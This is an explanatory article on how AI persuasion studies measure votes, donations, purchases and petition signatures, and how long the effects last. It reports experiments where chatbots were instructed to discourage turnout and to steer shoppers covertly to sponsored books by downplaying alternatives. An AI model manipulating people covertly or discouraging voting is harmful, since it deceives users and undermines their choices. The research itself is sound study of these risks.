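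An election also involves a second intention, whether to vote at all. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated their likelihood of voting 2.1 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and the equivalent gap among Trump supporters was 2.2 points. A ceiling effect probably reduced both gaps, because more than half of each group had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among those who hadn't, the gaps were 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 for Trump supporters. Results were weaker in Canada, where neither candidate's supporters showed a clear overall effect, and in Poland, where only Trzaskowski's did.

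### How five votes become ten per cent

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, Lin and colleagues also describe the Canadian and Polish results in terms of vote switching. About 10 in 100 of the people who didn't initially support the AI's candidate switched their stated vote to that candidate. A voter may find this startling but consider a 5-point move on a slider trivial, although the same conversations produced both.

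Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people meet an AI that argues for candidate A, and that 50 of them initially support A and 50 support B. Five of B's supporters, who were at 40 on the scale towards A, move to 60 and say they will now vote for A. Nobody else moves at all. All of the following statements are then true:

- The average preference moved by 1 point (5 × 20 ÷ 100).
- A's share of the stated vote rose by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%.
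- The AI won over 10% of the people who opposed its candidate.
- A's lead over B grew by 10 percentage points, from nothing to 55 against 45.

The slider average is small because it spreads five people's change over everyone, while the 10% is large because it leaves out the 50 people who had no vote to switch. A campaign manager would care about the lead, since each switched vote adds one to A's total and takes one from B's. A psychologist who wanted to know how much a typical person's opinion changed would prefer the average.

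As with belief flips, the average can rise without anyone switching. One of the referees who assessed the paper for *Nature* pointed out that a strong partisan who moves from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. The researchers replied with the stated-vote results. In all three countries, stated votes shifted about as much as preferences did, so the slider wasn't just recording small concessions from people who would never switch.

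The choices on offer also affect the number of switched votes. Poland elects its president in two rounds, and Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote in the crowded first round and in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. Among the same people after the same conversation, the gap in Nawrocki's stated vote was 6.3 percentage points for the first round and 13.3 for the runoff. Someone who supports a minor candidate can come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski without changing their first-round vote, and that change is measured only by the runoff question.

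A vote question is also less precise than a slider, because it misses shifts in preference that don't change a person's vote. The three experiments would have needed about 1.5 to 2.3 times as many participants to estimate the stated-vote gaps as precisely as the preference gaps, judging by the widths of their confidence intervals.

An imprecise vote question can hide differences between ways of persuading. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The gap in Poilievre's stated vote also fell, from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points. For Carney, and for both Polish candidates in the first round, the estimated falls in stated vote were small enough to be due to chance. The vote question was more likely too imprecise to show the difference, though the Polish results alone might suggest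 that facts change preferences but not votes.

### Voting intentions are not votes

The referees also objected that the study didn't measure real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues agreed, and explained that they had avoided doing so for ethical reasons. They debriefed participants before each election, partly so that the experiment wouldn't affect real votes, and they acknowledge in the paper that they therefore have only self-reports. In the American debriefing, they told people that the AI had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages weren't impartial advice. Even complete records of how these people voted therefore couldn't be used to measure the effect of the conversations alone.

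Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, political communication researchers who signed their review, questioned the preference scale because a rating of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. They also wondered whether making people compare the two candidates had inflated the effect. The study's researchers answered that the vote question, which offered other candidates and the option of not voting, showed effects of a similar size. That is a good answer to the concern about the scale's format, but participants still give nothing up when they state a vote, just as when they rate a candidate.

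Nai and Vargiu noticed a further problem in the American experiment, where the AI had instructions both to win people over to its candidate and to discourage the opponent's initial supporters from voting. A Harris supporter could therefore hear a case for Trump and reasons to stay at home, and if both worked, Trump would gain no vote. Lin and colleagues dropped the second instruction in Canada. They list the mixed message as one possible reason the effects were smaller in the United States. They also list how much Americans had already heard about Trump and the difference between two-party and multi-party elections, but the experiments can't separate these explanations.

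Accounts differ on how much participants knew. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper says they knew the AI would try to persuade them, and cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. But according to the paper's supplementary material, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact. That introduction gives participants less of a hint about the desired answer, although they would soon recognize the AI's aim when it spends three rounds praising one candidate.

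### How much behaviour follows

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour for decades, mostly outside politics. Much of the early evidence was correlational. For example, people who intended to exercise more did exercise more, but fitness or free time could have caused both the intention and the exercise. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and checked what those people went on to do.

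On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Changing intentions did change behaviour, but only by a little over half as much. If half of a control group intends to act and half does act, the rough conversion from standardised units to odds ratios implies that the treatments would raise the share who intend to act to about 77% and the share who act to about 66%.

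Multiplying every intention effect by that ratio would be a mistake. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had changed intentions, which favours studies where chance exaggerated the change, so the true gap between effects on intentions and effects on behaviour may be somewhat narrower. A treatment can also affect behaviour without changing intentions, for example by reminding people of a deadline. And the ratio is an average over very different acts, so it can't be used to forecast ballots from the Canadian shift in stated votes.

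In a later review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. This differs from the ratio above because it describes how often people follow through, whether or not anyone has tried to persuade them, while the 2006 figures describe how much extra behaviour a treatment produces.

People fail to act on their intentions when they forget, miss the chance, run into an obstacle, find something more pressing to do or change their minds. Habit can also override an intention, as when someone who means to take the bus gets into the car as usual. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less influence on behaviour when people had little control over the act, or when the circumstances favoured habit.

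Part of the gap between stated intentions and signatures comes from who changes their answer. Someone whom a persuader moves from a 10% to a 30% stated chance of signing will still probably not sign, and someone moved from 95% to 100% would almost certainly have signed anyway. Both changes raise the average stated intention but probably don't add a signature.

The gap between intention and action is smaller when the act is easy, the opportunity comes soon and the person has decided when and where to do it. It is also smaller when the intention has been stable for some time, which Sheeran and Webb treat as one of the best signs that people will act on it. A petition form that opens straight after a chat takes little effort to sign and leaves little time to forget. A vote is harder to predict. Most of the Americans in the first experiment were already certain that they would vote, so few were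 likely to stay at home. But those who switched candidates had formed their new intention within minutes, and there were two more months of campaigning in which they could switch back.

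## Donations, purchases and other actions

A donation, unlike a rating or a stated intention, leaves the person being persuaded with less money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) therefore contrasts giving money with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude. Having to pay discourages people from answering out of politeness or without thinking. But in persuasion experiments the cost is often tiny, and readers can learn little from the result unless they know who paid it.

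### Who pays

In recent donation experiments with AI, researchers pay participants a fee for their time, add a bonus, and invite them to donate some of the bonus. When participants can keep whatever they don't donate, donating costs them money, even if only a little. Choosing which of two charities receives a fixed sum would cost them nothing and would show only which charity they preferred.

The sums participants could donate were small. In the first of their two experiments, Caffier and colleagues let participants divide a $0.10 bonus, paid on top of a $1 fee. In their study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a £1 bonus, about five minutes' pay for persuadees, who earned roughly £12 an hour. Both studies used real charities. Giving also took little effort, because the researchers already held the money and participants didn't need a bank card.

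People can still donate to please the researchers. De Quidt and colleagues found that hints about the desired result change how people behave in paid tasks as well as what they say. This demand effect can make a rating false. The charity gets a donation whatever the donor's motive, but a donation influenced by demand is a poor guide to what the same person would do with no researcher watching.

### Whether people give, and how much

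The average donation equals the share of people who give multiplied by the average gift among givers. Economists call the share the extensive margin and the average gift the intensive margin. In this invented example, two persuaders raise the average donation by the same 10p in different ways.

| Group of 100 people | People who give | Average gift among givers | Average across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
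| Control | 50 | 40p | 20p |
| Persuader A | 75 | 40p | 30p |
| Persuader B | 50 | 60p | 30p |

A charity that hopes to contact its donors again would prefer A, who found 25 new ones.

Whether people give and how much they give may respond to different things. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed 1,017 conversations from 2019 in which one person asked another to give part of their task earnings to Save the Children. About 53.6% gave, and their average gift was $4.05, which works out to $2.17 per person asked. A language model labelled how interested the person being asked seemed in each reply. People who gave had shown more interest than people who didn't, but among givers, interest did not correlate with the size of the gift.

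When the persuader tried to induce guilt, 32.7% of persuadees donated, compared with 56.0% in other conversations. Those who donated also gave less on average. Dividing the average donations that Petrova and colleagues report by these shares gives about $2.05 per donor in the guilt conversations and $4.18 in the others. However, the persuaders' techniques were not randomly assigned, and some persuaders may have turned to guilt only after the other person had started to refuse.

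Even in a randomised experiment, the average gift among givers can mislead, and so can the share of people who sign a petition after opening its page. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would give an average of 40p each without persuasion, and a persuader gets another 25 to give 10p each without changing what the first 50 give. The average gift among givers falls from 40p to 30p, although nobody has given less and the average across all 100 people has risen from 20p to 22.5p.

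### Claude and the canvassers

In the last of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. They chose Save the Children as the cause because the firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed Claude, which had done best in the earlier studies, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

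Software assigned 2,888 people to a conversation with Claude, a conversation with a canvasser or a control conversation. The typical persuasive conversation lasted about ten minutes. Everyone could then give any part of their £1 bonus to the charity. The analysis adjusted for age, ideology, initial willingness to donate and initial support for the charity.

| Comparison | Extra donation per person | 95% interval |
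|---|---|---|
| Claude and control | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers and control | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude and canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from dividing 21.3p by 6.6p. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p gap, because both effects depend on the average donation in a control group of only 341 people, which cancels out of the gap. If that group happened to be 4p less generous than usual, the true effects would be 17.3p and 2.6p, and the ratio would be almost seven. If it was 4p more generous, they would be 25.3p and 10.6p, and the ratio would be 2.4.

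The share of persuadees who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average gift among givers was 12.9p higher. These figures don't add up to 14.7p because the larger average gift applies only to people who gave.

If the estimates are right, Claude's lead came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. Six extra donors in every 100 people can give at most £1 each, which adds at most 6p to the average across everyone. At least 8.7p of the 14.7p gap in average donations must therefore have come from larger gifts.

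It is less clear how Claude did this. Persuadees rated their conversation partner on seven techniques for encouraging donations, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on helping people plan how they would act. Claude had been instructed to use facts about what donations achieve, and its lead on that technique was 10.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who felt convinced may have given high ratings for everything.

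### A bonus and a bank account

People may give away a bonus more easily than money they have already planned to spend. This alone wouldn't inflate the treatment effect, because the control group had the same bonus. But a bonus might also make people easier to persuade, because they are less reluctant to give. It could also shrink the treatment effect, because someone who would have given 80p anyway has only 20p left to add.

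The £1 limit is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to real fundraising. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, a canvasser on £140 an hour cost about £23 for a ten-minute conversation that raised an extra 6.6p. The £1 may also be a poor stand-in for larger sums. A person who gives 60p instead of 40p after a chat might still refuse to pay £10 a month, which would require checking their household budget and handing over bank details. Regular giving also needs a motive that lasts, and neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable when persuadees made a new donation decision months later.

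Hackenburg and colleagues call the outcome low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations. The ranking of the AI and the canvassers is better supported than the size of either effect, since both asked similar people for the same money. But the ranking applies only to typed conversations between strangers, and the canvassers might do better if people could see and hear them.

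### Ten cents and six charities

AI has also done well in donation experiments without a conversation. Caffier and colleagues showed each participant six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different charity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the others. In the first experiment (658 participants), the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second (642 participants), they were ordinary Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible.

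In both experiments, the AI posts raised more money, attracted more engagement and were rated more persuasive, though the differences in donations were small. The researchers also varied whether a post suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. A deliberate mismatch hurt in the first experiment, and a good match helped in the second.

Participants divided a single ten-cent bonus between themselves and all six charities. Suppose someone would give away six cents whatever the posts said. If four cents go to charities with AI posts and two to charities with human posts, the charities with AI posts get two cents more, but total giving is unchanged. Since every participant saw both kinds of post, the experiments can show that AI posts attract a larger share of donations but not that they increase giving. The Save the Children experiment had one charity and a control group, so it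 could measure an increase.

### Choosing a book

Advertisers face the same distinction between winning customers from a rival and creating new ones. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" but didn't tell most participants. Because sponsored books were no better or worse on average, people would choose one about 20% of the time if nothing influenced them.

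Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
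| Chatbot had instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% |

The 34-point difference between the persuasive and neutral chatbots is more informative than the comparison with search, because both chatbot groups used the same interface. The paper reports that the rate with AI persuasion was nearly three times the rate with search, but the search rate was not clearly above the 20% expected by chance, so the advertisement in that comparison had little or no effect.

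A demand effect is less likely here than in a chat that openly argues for a policy, because only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. The labels and the warning made the aim much more obvious but didn't clearly change how many people chose a sponsored book.

The chatbots also made the alternatives look worse by adding caveats to other books or describing them flatly, a technique that is of little use when a persuadee rates a single policy. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. Enthusiastic praise, which nearly every sponsored book received, had no clear link to the outcome. The models chose their techniques in response to each customer, so these correlations may not be causal.

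After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 in cash, so none of them bought anything. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash, although the books cost $7.40 on average.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the similar rates show genuine conviction, because people would have taken the dollar more often if the chatbot had pushed them towards a book they didn't want. But about two-thirds of participants took the dollar, and many may have cared so little about any of the books that replacing one with another made no difference. The researchers also designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

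Even so, a publisher could profit from this kind of influence. If about 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, roughly 21 in 100 would have kept a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, compared with 8 in 100 after using the search page. The number who wanted any book would have stayed the same.

Participants could change their minds after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, but that drop was statistically unclear. After the experiment ended, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the ebooks, so they paid people the retail price instead. This couldn't have affected anyone's choices, which had already been made.

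### An AI writing tool on Change.org

Paid participants have agreed in advance to read or chat, and the researchers present them with the request to donate or buy. Outside such studies, people have to come across a request before they can act on it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a Cornell-led study since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is based on 1.5 million petitions collected from Change.org. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October, eleven weeks before users in Australia.

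The researchers used this delay for a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell from 40% to 36% in the countries with the tool and rose from 40% to 41% in Australia. The estimated effect of access would be −4 − 1 = −5 percentage points. The method assumes that without the tool, the trends in both groups would have been parallel, as they were before it arrived.

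Access made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of about half, and made its vocabulary more varied. In a sample of 417 petitions, independent raters judged those written with access more persuasive on average. But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this second decline could be due to chance.

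The strength of the evidence that the tool reduced signatures depends on how the researchers calculate the uncertainty. If they group the data by month, the 5.3-point fall is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). If they group it by country, the 95% interval runs from −11.6 to 1.0 points. The harm is therefore uncertain, but both calculations count against a large benefit.

These figures describe access to the tool, which many people didn't use. By the last week before the Australian launch, a classifier labelled 67.9% of petitions in the other countries as AI-generated, compared with 27.7% in Australia. The tool had therefore raised the number of AI-generated petitions by about 40 in every 100. If an AI draft raised a petition's chance of reaching ten signatures by 10 points, the overall share should have risen by about 4 points, which is outside even the wider interval.

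Corpus and colleagues also studied 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, 30% of first petitions and 25% of second ones received a comment within 30 days. Second petitions also tended to do worse among people who never had access, and the difference between the two declines was small enough to be due to chance, so the drop does not add clear evidence that access did harm.

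More persuasive writing may not bring more signatures, because the number of signatures equals the number of visitors multiplied by the share who sign, and the text most directly affects that share. If 100 people visit a petition and 10% sign, it reaches a threshold of ten signatures. If a better text persuades 15% to sign but only 60 people visit, the petition gets nine signatures and misses the threshold.

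One of the study's three proposed explanations is that people who let AI write their petition feel less attached to it and share it less. Isabel Corpus, the study's first author, told the Italian news agency AGI that people rarely sign a petition because they are browsing the site, and more often arrive because someone they trust has shared it. Another explanation is that AI improved the style of the petitions but not the substance, and titles did become less specific. The third is that readers suspected AI had written the text. This is harder to assess, but at the time Change.org gave readers no sign that a petition might be AI-written.

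The ratings of persuasiveness fit the first explanation, though they don't prove it. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point on the raters' five-point scale was associated with 2.8 times the odds of reaching ten signatures. Afterwards, it was associated with about 1.5 times the odds. A persuasive petition may once have been a sign that its author was committed and would also promote it, whereas with an AI draft, an author could have persuasive text without that commitment.

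A conversation with an AI persuader is a different treatment from the Change.org tool, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections, while the tool wrote one draft for the petition's author and had no contact with readers. The tool also used a language model from 2023. The results are good evidence that a text raters find persuasive won't necessarily gather more signatures, but they provide little evidence about whether a conversation can get a person to sign. Petition experiments with paid participants test that directly.

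### Large effects and small audiences

If ten minutes with Claude raises three times as much as ten minutes with a professional, a sceptic might expect to see large effects outside paid studies by now. The Change.org tool was available to every petition writer in three countries but brought no visible gain. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that limited attention and existing attitudes have long made it hard to change opinions on a large scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

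One reply is that the laboratory effects are real but few people are exposed to the messages. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's total impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how much it moves each of them. Tappin also co-wrote the study with canvassers, which makes the similar point that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

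Suppose a charity invites 100,000 people to talk to a chatbot. If 1% accept and each gives 21p more as a result, the charity gains £210. If 50,000 people instead read an email that raises their average donation by 1p, it gains £500. The 1% is invented, but a low acceptance rate is plausible. The political conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes, and they cite Chen and colleagues (2026) to support the view that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

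The arithmetic in the exposure argument is sound, so the lack of visible effects in the world is weak evidence against the laboratory results. But the argument doesn't show that those results would hold outside the laboratory. People who are paid to chat may be more attentive, or more willing to go along with a request, than people who don't have to be there. The Change.org data can't show whether the results would hold, because Corpus and colleagues had no data on how many people visited each petition.

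A field experiment could separate the two explanations. A charity would randomly choose whom to invite to a chat, then record donations from everyone in both groups, including those who ignored the invitation. If 1% of those invited took part and the invited group gave an average of 0.21p more per person than the uninvited group, each conversation would have added about 21p, assuming that the invitation alone had no effect. A much smaller increase per conversation would mean that exposure isn't the only limit. The experiment would have to be very large because a difference of 0.21p is hard to detect when donations vary so much from person to person.

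Exposure also limits some outcomes less than others. A charity or a political campaign has to persuade strangers to start a conversation, while a shopping assistant talks to people who come to it for advice. Salvi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025. A company that wanted to influence those customers would only have to change the assistant's instructions.

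## How long the effects last

If a participant donates 60p, the charity keeps the money even if the participant later has second thoughts, but a change of opinion can fade. Someone who moves 10 points towards a policy during a chat on Monday may be back where they started by Friday. A rating taken straight after the chat can't detect that, so researchers have to contact the same people again to find out whether the change lasted.

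### Asking the same people again

In a follow-up, researchers invite all participants, including the control group, to a short second survey weeks or months later. Participants rate the same statements without another conversation, and the researchers again subtract the control group's average from the persuaded group's.

The control group has to be re-surveyed on the same date because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. In the earlier invented example, both groups began at 50, and the persuaded group finished at 62 and the control group at 52. Suppose that a month later the persuaded group is at 57 and the control group, after some favorable news coverage of the policy, is at 53. The remaining effect is 57 − 53 = 4 points out of the original 10. A researcher who re-surveyed only the persuaded group would find that it had kept 7 of its 12 points, and would overestimate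 how much of the effect had lasted.

People who don't answer the follow-up survey can bias the result, just as dropout during the experiment can. Suppose that after a month, half of a persuaded group is still 8 points higher because of the chat and the other half has slipped back completely, so the true remaining effect is 4 points. If everyone in the first half returns but only half of the second half does, the average effect among those who return is 5.3 points. This pattern is plausible because people who enjoyed the conversation might be both more persuaded and more willing to take another survey. Dropout that is unrelated to people's opinions makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

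The earlier check for dropout, which replaces each missing rating with the person's first one, gives the correct figure of 4 points here because everyone who dropped out had returned to their first rating. Usually some dropouts haven't, so the check underestimates the lasting effect.

### The retention share

The retention share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, or 4 ÷ 10 = 40% in the first example. Both effects have to be measured in the same re-surveyed conversations. If the participants who returned had moved by 12 points immediately after the conversation, dividing their later effect by the 10-point average for all participants would make the effect look more durable than it was.

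The retention share compares an effect's size at two times, so it doesn't show how the effect changed between them or what will happen next. For example, three effects could all start at 10 points and stand at 4 points after a month, but follow different paths during that month and afterward.

| Time since the conversation | Loses 60% of what is left each month | Drops within a day, then holds | Falls in a straight line |
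|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two weeks | 6.3 | 4 | 7 |
| One month | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three months | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ten months | 0.0 | 4 | 0 |

A campaign that talks to voters three months before an election would get a lasting gain from the second kind of effect and almost nothing from the other two. Researchers would need at least a third survey, and preferably more, to tell the three kinds of effect apart.

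### Two weeks to one month

The shortest of these follow-ups found no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. The AI dialogue raised humility scores by 0.41 standardised units, and the retention share after 14 days was 102%. But the 95% interval for the change between the two dates is wide enough that the true effect at two weeks could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the immediate effect. The dialogue also encouraged people to reflect on their own thinking, which is quite different from arguing for a policy.

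The effects on political attitudes faded much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed participants from their first experiment one month later. Some had talked to GPT-4o about one of ten fixed issues, some about an issue from a broader set, and some had only read a 200-word message it wrote.

| What persuadees did | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after one month (points) | Retention share |
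|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o, ten fixed issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Talked to GPT-4o, broader set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Read a message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Given the uncertainty in the two effects, these shares could range from roughly 24% to 48% in the first row and from 23% to 76% in the third. The procedure may also have affected how long the changes lasted. Persuadees wrote down why their attitude had shifted, which may have reinforced the new attitude, and then read a debrief, which may have weakened it.

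The comparison between the chat and the message matters more for choosing an outcome measure. Immediately afterwards, the chat was 2.9 points more persuasive. Over the month it lost 2.8 points of that lead (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2), leaving almost no difference, although the real difference could still be a point or two either way. Measuring only the immediate effect would therefore favour the chat, even though the results after a month give no clear reason to prefer it. The chat takes a participant about nine minutes, compared with perhaps one for the message.

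### A third retained, or a quarter, or nothing clear

Lin and colleagues went back to the Americans in their presidential election experiment more than a month after the conversations, and 84% of them answered. Lin and colleagues conclude that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. Their figure isn't a retention share in the sense above, because it doesn't come from dividing one treatment effect by another. It comes from a regression on individual people:

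change by follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × first rating

b should be 1 if people keep all of their immediate change and 0 if they keep none of it. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44). It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first rating.

The researchers chose the regression for its precision. The immediate gap between people who talked with the pro-Harris AI and people who talked with the pro-Trump AI was only 2.9 points. If a third of that gap remained at follow-up, it would be about 1 point, which is hard to detect by comparing groups directly. In the researchers' simulations, the regression gave a statistically significant result in 85% of the settings they tried, compared with 41% for a direct comparison of groups at follow-up.

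However, the simulations added random error only to the follow-up rating, while real people's first two ratings contain it too. If nobody's opinion ever changed and each rating missed the person's true opinion by a random amount, the second rating would still help predict the third, even with the first already in the regression, because it adds information about the true opinion. If all the ratings correlated at 0.94, the level in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, b would be 0.94 ÷ 1.94, or 0.48, even though the AI had persuaded nobody. A value above zero is therefore poor evidence that persuasion lasted, though the calculation doesn't prove that 0.34 is an artefact, because people who remember their first answer and repeat it would lower b.

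The direct comparison avoids this problem because it relies on random assignment. The remaining gap in candidate preference was 26% of the original, or about 0.8 points, which was small enough to be due to chance. The gap in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 percentage points at follow-up (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), almost the same as the original gap, while the gap for Trump had fallen from 2.2 percentage points to zero (−2.6 to 2.6). The researchers hadn't planned either vote analysis in advance. The experiment is compatible with either a third of the effect surviving or none of it.

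### Two months, for conspiracy beliefs

The best-known claim of durability concerns beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) randomly assigned Americans who believed a conspiracy theory either to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds or to have a control conversation. The model answered each person's own theory with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on a 0–100 scale, which would take someone from 80 to 64. The effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab.

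In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published a correction to their data and analysis. The number of believers in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the revised summary still reports a 20% reduction that remained after two months. The two-month result depends on only part of the sample, because only the first of the two experiments had follow-ups, at ten days and two months. In the corrected files, that experiment contributed 748 of the 2,094 people who passed screening, and some of them will not have returned for the follow-ups.

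Later work has mostly extended the immediate result. *Just the facts*, from the same team, tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people and found that the drop in belief held up in most of them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to a different set of theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Finding the same drop on the day of the conversation strengthens the case that it is real, but confirming that it lasts requires a separate replication.

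It isn't clear why changes in conspiracy beliefs last when more than half of the change in political attitudes disappears in a month. People regularly hear news and arguments from the other side of a political issue, whereas someone who has stopped believing that the Moon landing was faked may not hear about it again for a year. A factual correction may also be easier to remember than a case for a tax policy. Or the difference may come from the samples and the models. No experiment has tested both kinds of topic with the same conversation and follow-up, which would be the obvious way to find out.

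A corrected belief can last without making the person better at spotting the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes four weekly sessions in which people judged true and false items before, during and after getting help from a chatbot. The chatbot corrected their mistakes while they were using it, but their accuracy when judging items alone later in the same session fell by 7.7 percentage points each week. The researchers suspect short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue, since people partly recovered between sessions.

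### Five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted everyone from their comparison of AI with debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders. Of the 4,055 persuadees in the three attitude studies, 2,782 (69%) again rated each issue they had discussed. About ten months had passed for most of them, and about five for those in the canvasser study. This is the longest gap the researchers know of in any follow-up of AI conversations.

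| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

AI was still ahead, but by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The interval for this lead is narrower than the other two because the control group's random error cancels out, as in the donation study. The first two shares come from the paper and are based on unrounded effects, while the third is 1.5 divided by 5.6.

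Hackenburg and colleagues write only that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did. The table doesn't establish that AI's influence fades more slowly. If both had kept 14% of their effect, AI's lead would be 0.14 × 5.6, or about 0.8 points, which is well within the interval. The humans' remaining effect is too small to detect, but it could be as large as 1.9 points, the same as the estimate for AI.

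The researchers had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than the debaters'. Psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and AI's long, instant replies may have given persuadees less chance to think of counter-arguments than a debater's short, slow ones. The results show no sign of faster fading, but the intervals are so wide that the test would have missed a moderate difference.

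Nearly a third of the persuadees didn't answer the follow-up. Those who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and AI still led when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for uneven dropout. The researchers had preregistered the original studies but not the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it. Many people had taken part several times, sometimes discussing the same issue in more than one study. Someone who served as a control for an issue in the first study could have discussed it with a persuader in the second, which would make the lasting effects look smaller than they are.

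Together, the one-month and ten-month results suggest that attitudes may fall back quickly at first and then slowly. The share of the effect remaining was 40% after one month and 14% in the re-survey after ten, which implies a loss of only about 11% a month after the first. If effects had kept losing 60% a month, only about a hundredth of 1% would have remained after ten months. However, the two figures come from different models, issues and people, and the lower end of the interval for AI would mean a retention share of only 3%. A single experiment with surveys after a day, a week, a month and a year would be much better evidence.

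### When lasting matters

The 1,528 people who talked to Claude about Save the Children gave 21p more on average than the control group, and the charity keeps that money even if they have since changed their minds. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave persuadees from that study a new £1 to keep or donate, and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers. People who had talked to Claude gave an estimated 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% interval −2.2p to 5.0p). The difference had been 14.7p on the day of the conversation, so at most about a third of it remained.

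This null result concerns whether one conversation makes someone a more generous donor in future, so it does not diminish the first donation. The measure may also miss some lasting goodwill, because people who remember giving before may feel that they have done their share.

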